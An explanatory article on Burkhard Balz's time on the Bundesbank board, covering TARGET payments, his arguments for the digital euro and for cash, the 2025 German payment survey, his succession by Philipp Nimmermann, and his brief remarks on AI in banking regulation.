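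The Bundesbank now owes Bank A €2 million less, and the Spanish central bank owes Bank B €2 million more. To balance this, another entry in the central banks' own books worsens the Bundesbank's position towards the ECB by €2 million and improves the Spanish central bank's by the same amount. The running totals are the "TARGET balances" that German economists have argued about since the euro crisis. The Bundesbank has had a very large claim on the ECB for years, so a payment like this one slightly reduces that claim.

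Clearing houses, including one that the Bundesbank runs, collect most everyday transfers in batches, and the banks settle the totals instead of putting each transfer through T2 separately. Instant payments use separate systems that work around the clock.

The Bundesbank developed T2 with the central banks of France, Italy and Spain, and the four operate it under rules set by the Governing Council. T2 replaced TARGET2 in March 2023, about sixteen months later than first planned. Balz was responsible for the Bundesbank's share of the work, but thousands of banks also had to adapt to the system and the Governing Council set the launch date, so it would be wrong to give him personal credit for the launch or blame him for the delay.

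Cash management included developing and buying banknotes, running the branches that supply banks with cash, and storing gold. The digital euro department had a retail project, which prepared a means of payment for the public, and a wholesale project, which dealt with settlement between financial institutions. The wholesale project included trades recorded on distributed ledgers, which are databases that several institutions share and keep synchronised. The Centre for International Central Bank Dialogue, the smallest of his areas, organised training and exchanges with central banks abroad.

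### His departure

Balz gave his farewell speech at the end of the Bundesbank's annual payments conference, before about 200 people from banks, universities and public bodies. The Bundesbank's *Payments Symposium 2026* (2026) reports that he looked back on his time in office and urged them to keep cooperating, because a new way of paying succeeds only if all the important firms in the market support it. Lienenkämper had also spoken there about payments, but that is not evidence that he took over Balz's departments in September. Balz's term ended on 31 August 2026, after exactly eight years.

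The law would have allowed Balz a second term, but by then Baden-Württemberg, where the Greens governed with the CDU, had the right to suggest a candidate. The coalition's leaders agreed on Philipp Nimmermann in June 2026, according to a Handelsblatt report summarised in osna.fm's *Green Politician Philipp Nimmermann Appointed to Bundesbank Board*. The state's Green finance minister, Danyal Bayaz, had favoured him. The Bundesbank's board raised no objections in September, as Dow Jones reported in *Bundesbank-Vorstand hat keine Einwände gegen Philipp Nimmermann* (2026), and the Bundesrat voted for him nine days later.

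Nimmermann was the first Green politician to join the board. He had spent fifteen years at BHF Bank in Frankfurt, rising to chief economist, and had then been a state secretary in Schleswig-Holstein, Hesse and finally the federal economics ministry, where he was responsible for energy and climate policy until 2025, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung. Like Balz, he had worked in both commercial banking and party politics. He had been out of government for about a year when the Bundesrat chose him.

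Succeeding Balz did not automatically make Nimmermann responsible for payments, cash or the digital euro, just as Balz had not simply taken over Thiele's departments in 2018.

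## What he argued as a central banker about payments, cash and AI

In his last year at the Bundesbank, Balz repeatedly argued in speeches for the digital euro, a proposed electronic form of central bank money for the public. He was also helping to prepare it as a member of the Eurosystem's high-level task force on central bank digital currency, according to Point Zero Forum's *Featured speakers*.

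Balz's speeches are reliable evidence of the positions he took in public and how he justified them. They can't show what he thought privately, because a board member speaks for an institution and staff usually help with the text. Two speeches he gave in February 2026 contain the same sentence about Europe no longer outsourcing its sovereignty, and President Joachim Nagel took up the same theme that June in *The digital euro* (2026). The speeches also can't show that Balz influenced the law, because the ECB was campaigning for the same project and his effect would be hard to separate from everyone else's.

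### The case for a digital euro

Balz's most concrete argument was about dependence on American payment companies. In March 2026 he told the newspaper Welt am Sonntag that about two-thirds of all transactions go through US firms, according to osna.fm's *Bundesbank Defends Digital Euro, Signals Decision May Happen by 2026*. That can't be right for Germany if "all transactions" includes cash, because only 55% of purchases there were cashless in 2025. He was more careful in *Cash and the digital euro*, a speech to the cash industry in Berlin on 8 June 2026, where he said that around two-thirds of card payments in the euro area go through international card schemes headquartered outside Europe. A card scheme, such as Visa or Mastercard, sets the rules and runs the network that connects a shopper's bank with the shop's. Thirteen of the 21 euro countries have no scheme of their own.

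The narrower figure is still large enough to support his argument. Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business in March 2022, which showed how quickly a country can lose access to these networks. In *Future-proofing Europe's financial system*, a speech to a fintech conference in Brussels on 3 February 2026, Balz compared Europe's financial dependence with its earlier reliance on Russian gas. A digital euro would reduce this dependence only if people used it, and a shopper who is happy with a Visa card has little reason to switch. This helps explain why Balz insisted on strong legal tender status, which would oblige most shops to accept the digital euro.

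His second argument was resilience. When the power failed across Spain and Portugal in April 2025, card terminals stopped working but people could still pay in cash. The digital euro would have an offline version, which moves money directly between two phones or cards without an internet connection. This would help in a network failure or a short power cut, but less in a long one, because phones run out of battery. It is also difficult to build, because an offline device can't check a central record to see whether its owner has already spent the same money elsewhere, so a secure chip has to prevent this. Balz conceded in *Foundations of resilience* (2026), a speech in Antalya in April, that the offline version had technical limitations.

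He also argued that the public needs central bank money in digital form. A bank balance is the bank's promise to pay, and people trust it partly because they can turn it into cash whenever they like. Balz feared that this source of trust would weaken as cash disappeared from daily life. This is the most speculative part of his case, because Swedes rarely pay in cash and still trust their bank accounts, and deposit insurance and supervision also support that trust.

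Balz also worried about stablecoins, which are privately issued digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value against a currency, nearly always the dollar. In *European finance at the fault lines of transatlantic relations*, a speech in London in February 2026, he warned that Europe could become dependent on the dollar in a new way if such tokens became a common means of payment. He did not want to ban private tokens, and hoped that well-regulated euro tokens would compete with the dollar ones.

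He was stricter about "multi-issuance", where companies in different countries issue the same token. Suppose an EU company has issued 1 billion one-dollar tokens and holds $1 billion in reserve, while its American partner has issued 9 billion identical ones. If holders bring 2 billion tokens to the EU company in a panic, its reserve is $1 billion short until the partner sends money. Balz told the Brussels conference that authorities should treat such arrangements as breaking EU law unless the companies dealt with these risks.

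He supported two Eurosystem projects for trades between financial institutions. Pontes would connect distributed-ledger platforms to the existing settlement systems, so that a buyer's central bank money and a seller's securities change hands at the same time. Appia is a longer-term study of how the whole market might work on shared platforms. The retail digital euro would do little for these trades, and it would not compete directly with dollar stablecoins in crypto trading, which is still their main use.

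### A €100 purchase and the holding limit

Suppose a customer has €40 in digital euros and €500 in a linked bank account, and wants to buy a pair of shoes for €100. Under the current design, the payment would still go through if the customer has agreed to automatic top-ups from the bank account. Central bankers call this the "reverse waterfall".

| Stage | Customer's digital euros | Customer's bank account | Received in shop's bank account |
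|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | €40 | €500 | €0 |
| After the top-up | €100 | €440 | €0 |
| After the payment | €0 | €440 | €100 |

The customer's bank takes the missing €60 from the account and gives up €60 of its balance at the central bank, and the customer receives €60 in new digital euros. The full €100 then goes to the shop. Businesses would not be able to keep digital euros, so the shop's bank immediately converts the money into an ordinary deposit and receives €100 at the central bank. The customer sees a single payment, which should take a few seconds.

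The top-up needs a connection to the bank. If the shop and the customer are both offline and the phone holds only €40, the customer can't buy the shoes this way.

The holding limit restricts how much a person can keep in digital euros, but not how much they can spend on a purchase. The ECB has often used €3,000 per person in its calculations, but the law has not fixed a figure. With a €3,000 limit, somebody who has €2,900 and receives €300 from a friend would keep €100 of it in digital euros, and the other €200 would go to their linked bank account. The same person could still buy a €5,000 sofa, because the extra money needed would pass straight from the bank account to the shop. Under the Council's position, the ECB would set the limit below a ceiling agreed by the governments.

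### Objections from banks, legislators and privacy advocates

Banks worry most about losing deposits. If a customer moves €1,000 into digital euros, the bank loses €1,000 of cheap funding and has to replace it or lend less. In a crisis, millions of people could do this from their phones within minutes. Balz replied that the digital euro would pay no interest and that the holding limit would protect financial stability. He expected about 350 million people to have access, so with a €3,000 limit banks could lose at most about €1.05 trillion, if everyone held the maximum. A low limit therefore addresses the banks' objection fairly well, but it also weakens Balz's argument about safe public money, because people with larger savings could keep only a small part of their money in digital euros.

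Concerns about the project's cost are harder to answer. The German public banks' association, VÖB (2026), wanted a gradual introduction that used existing payment standards. Balz stressed that banks would distribute the digital euro through the apps and cards they already offer, and would keep their customers. This answers the fear that the central bank will displace them, but leaves open who pays for the new systems, which VÖB expected Parliament and the governments to negotiate as well. More than 50 banks had nevertheless shown interest in joining the pilot by the summer of 2026, and VÖB thought there was no longer any doubt that the digital euro would come.

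In Parliament, the strongest challenge came from Balz's former political group. Fernando Navarrete, a Spanish EPP member and ECON's rapporteur on the digital euro, proposed in October 2025 to introduce only the offline version at first. The Commission could have added the online version later, but only after finding that no private service covered the whole euro area. The proposal raised the question of whether a central bank should build something that companies may soon provide.

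Balz answered that companies had already had their chance. After 25 years of the euro, national systems still did not work across borders, which he called a market failure. The claim is plausible, because shoppers want a payment method that shops accept, while shops want one that shoppers already use. This makes it very hard for a newcomer to displace an established network. Wero, a mobile payment service owned by European banks, was trying to do so, and Balz welcomed it as an addition to the digital euro. In August 2026 the Bundesbank asked for the digital euro to be included in Wero's wallet, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Wero macht digitalem Euro Konkurrenz* (2026).

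If Wero spreads across the euro area, Balz's argument from market failure will become much weaker. His argument about dependence is a better reply to Navarrete, because an offline-only digital euro would have left payments for online shopping to the existing companies. Navarrete's condition did not win a majority, and ECON moved towards the Council's plan to introduce both the online and offline versions from the start.

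Privacy advocates object that a digital currency could give the state a record of what everyone buys. Balz replied in Berlin that the Eurosystem would not be able to identify users or see their purchases. Banks and other payment companies would check online payments as they do today, and offline payments would be almost as private as cash. If so, paying online with digital euros would be about as private as paying by card and much less private than paying in cash. His description of the digital euro as a "digital twin of cash" therefore fits only the offline version.

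In 2023 the EU's data protection authorities recommended that small online payments should also be exempt from tracing for anti-money-laundering purposes. Speeches cannot guarantee future protection, because the Eurosystem could remove a technical barrier and a later parliament could change the law. The Commission's proposal does address one common fear by forbidding the Eurosystem to issue money that works only for certain purchases.

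### Where the legislation stands

Balz told Welt am Sonntag in March 2026 that he still expected a decision that year. The governments had agreed on their negotiating position on 19 December 2025, but Parliament was slower than he had hoped. In April he expected Parliament to decide in May. ECON voted on 23 June, and Parliament adopted its position in the second week of July, according to the Bundesbank's introduction to an interview he gave the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung.

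As of early December 2026, that vote is the latest confirmed step towards the law. It allowed trilogues to begin, and VÖB thought in July that these could finish by the end of the year at best. The open questions included who controls the holding limit, what banks may charge, and whether a customer can top up a digital euro wallet from an account at a different bank. A deal in December would still need the final votes. If Balz meant a final law, his forecast was close to the best case.

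The Eurosystem has continued its technical work in the meantime. It plans to start a pilot in the second half of 2027 with selected payment companies, shops and its own staff, and could launch the digital euro in 2029. Germany would host one of the operating sites. As Balz told the Berlin conference, there can be no digital euro unless the law passes.

### Why he also defended cash

Balz promoted the digital euro but also kept praising banknotes. His responsibilities covered both, and the Commission had proposed a law on each as part of the same package. The cash law would strengthen the duty of shops to accept cash and require countries to keep it accessible. He probably had a tactical reason too, because many Germans suspect that the digital euro is a first step towards abolishing cash, and defending cash helped him to reassure them.

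But he also made a substantive argument in *Central bank policy in an evolving cash landscape*, a speech he gave in Washington in May 2026. He compared digital payments to a building's elevators and cash to its stairs. Most people take the elevator, he said, but nobody would feel safe in a high-rise without stairs.

Cash machines cost money to run even when few people use them. Suppose a machine costs €20,000 a year. With 20,000 withdrawals, each one costs €1, but with 10,000 it costs €2. The bank then has a reason to remove the machine, which would make cash less convenient and reduce its use further. Balz feared a similar decline in shops, which might stop accepting cash once few customers had any. He therefore wanted central banks to act before cash became scarce, whether or not they introduced a digital currency.

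Germany was still far from that point. In Antalya he cited a Bundesbank estimate that people lived on average 1.4 kilometres from the nearest place to withdraw cash. Germany had about 51,000 cash machines and 21,000 bank branches in 2023. He also pointed out that demand for banknotes rises in crises because people keep some at home as a precaution, even while they use fewer in shops. A digital euro with a low holding limit could not easily replace these cash reserves.

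The Bundesbank was closing little-used branches and replacing old buildings with larger cash centres, which Balz defended as a way to keep cash affordable. According to the Bundesbank, he also said in an interview with Handelsblatt in August 2026, shortly before he left, that he wanted to abolish one- and two-cent coins. These measures are consistent with his argument if shops and banks can still get cash easily, but each closure makes that a little harder for some of them.

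### The 2025 payment survey

In June 2026, the Bundesbank published new figures on how Germans pay. Its payment surveys go back to 2008. In earlier rounds, a sample of adults answered questions and then kept a diary of their payments for several days. More than 5,000 people took part in 2023. A diary is better than asking people to estimate how often they use cash, although participants can still forget small purchases.

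In 2025, 55% of recorded purchases were cashless and 45% were in cash, according to osna.fm's *Germany's Payments Shift*. This was the first cashless majority. Cash had fallen from 74% in 2017 to 58% in 2021 and 51% in 2023, and its decline has been steady since the pandemic. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Wende in Deutschland* (2026) also reported the change as a turning point.

Cash was still the most common payment method, at 45% of purchases. Debit cards followed with 26%, and most of these were girocards, the German banks' own card. Mobile payments rose by four percentage points to 10%, and online payment methods doubled to 6%. By value, debit cards led with 28%, while cash and bank transfers each had 23%, so the average cash payment was about half the size of the average payment overall.

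The survey figures support Balz's view that Germany needs both cash and digital money. Four in five respondents wanted to keep the option of paying in cash. Older people, those with low incomes or health problems, and those with little digital experience were more likely to use cash often. Yet about a quarter of respondents had wanted to pay digitally at least once in the previous month but could not.

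The survey results are less helpful for his argument about American companies. Germany depends less on foreign card schemes than many of its neighbours because the girocard is popular. The growth in mobile payments does support his argument, because many people pay by phone through Apple or Google, even if the card behind the payment is German. But the survey measured which payment methods people used, not whether they would want a digital euro.

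### What he said about AI

Balz said much less about artificial intelligence. His clearest remarks on it come from 12 June 2024, when he opened a Bundesbank symposium on banking supervision by video, having temporarily taken on supervisory work. The Bundesbank's *Bankenaufsicht im Dialog* (2024), the event's programme, gives the date.

He predicted that AI would probably transform all our lives, as well as banking, according to a summary by the Bundesbank (2024). He expected banks to find more uses for it, such as assessing borrowers and building risk management models. He suggested that in the distant future, regulation might be the only thing preventing AI from running a bank entirely on its own. He added that AI needed rules, and that the EU's AI Act now provided a framework for them. Because the summary paraphrases him, it isn't clear whether he meant the remark about AI running a bank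 as a warning or as a memorable way to introduce the need for regulation.

EU banking law would be a bigger obstacle to such a bank than the AI Act, because it already requires at least two people to direct a bank's business, and supervisors check whether they are suitable. The AI Act covers particular uses of AI. Systems that assess whether an individual can repay a loan count as high-risk, so their developers must manage the risks, document how the systems work and make human oversight possible. A bank's internal risk models generally do not fall into this category, and there is an exception for detecting fraud. The two uses that Balz mentioned therefore face quite different rules.

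The rules for credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 7 May, negotiators for Parliament and the governments provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, as VÖB reported in its July newsletter. The delay would become binding only once the amending law appeared in the EU's Official Journal and entered into force. Balz was right that Europe had a framework, but the credit scoring rules, the part most relevant to bank customers, did not yet apply when he spoke.

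By 2026 AI had disappeared from his speeches on the future of finance. His February speech in Brussels was about technological change and new risks but didn't mention AI. *Innovationen im Zahlungsverkehr* (2026), the Bundesbank's conference programme, scheduled ten minutes for his farewell speech on 26 August. The Bundesbank's short summary of that speech mentions cash and freedom of choice but not AI. Other speakers had discussed AI that morning, mainly as a tool against payment fraud.

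He may still have thought AI important. He was speaking about his own responsibilities, and his colleague Fritzi Köhler-Geib gave an interview that July on the threat AI poses to financial markets. He took no position in the 2024 summary or his 2026 speeches on wider dangers, such as people using AI to cause serious harm or losing control of advanced systems, but this is not evidence that he dismissed them.

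Three weeks after Balz left, the Bundesbank published *Agentic Payments* (2026), an article on payments by AI agents, programs that can decide when and how to pay without asking a person each time. It covers the risks that many similar agents will make the same mistake at once and that Europe will depend on foreign companies for the technology. Balz had a similar worry about foreign companies in card payments, but the article gives the Bundesbank's view, not necessarily his.
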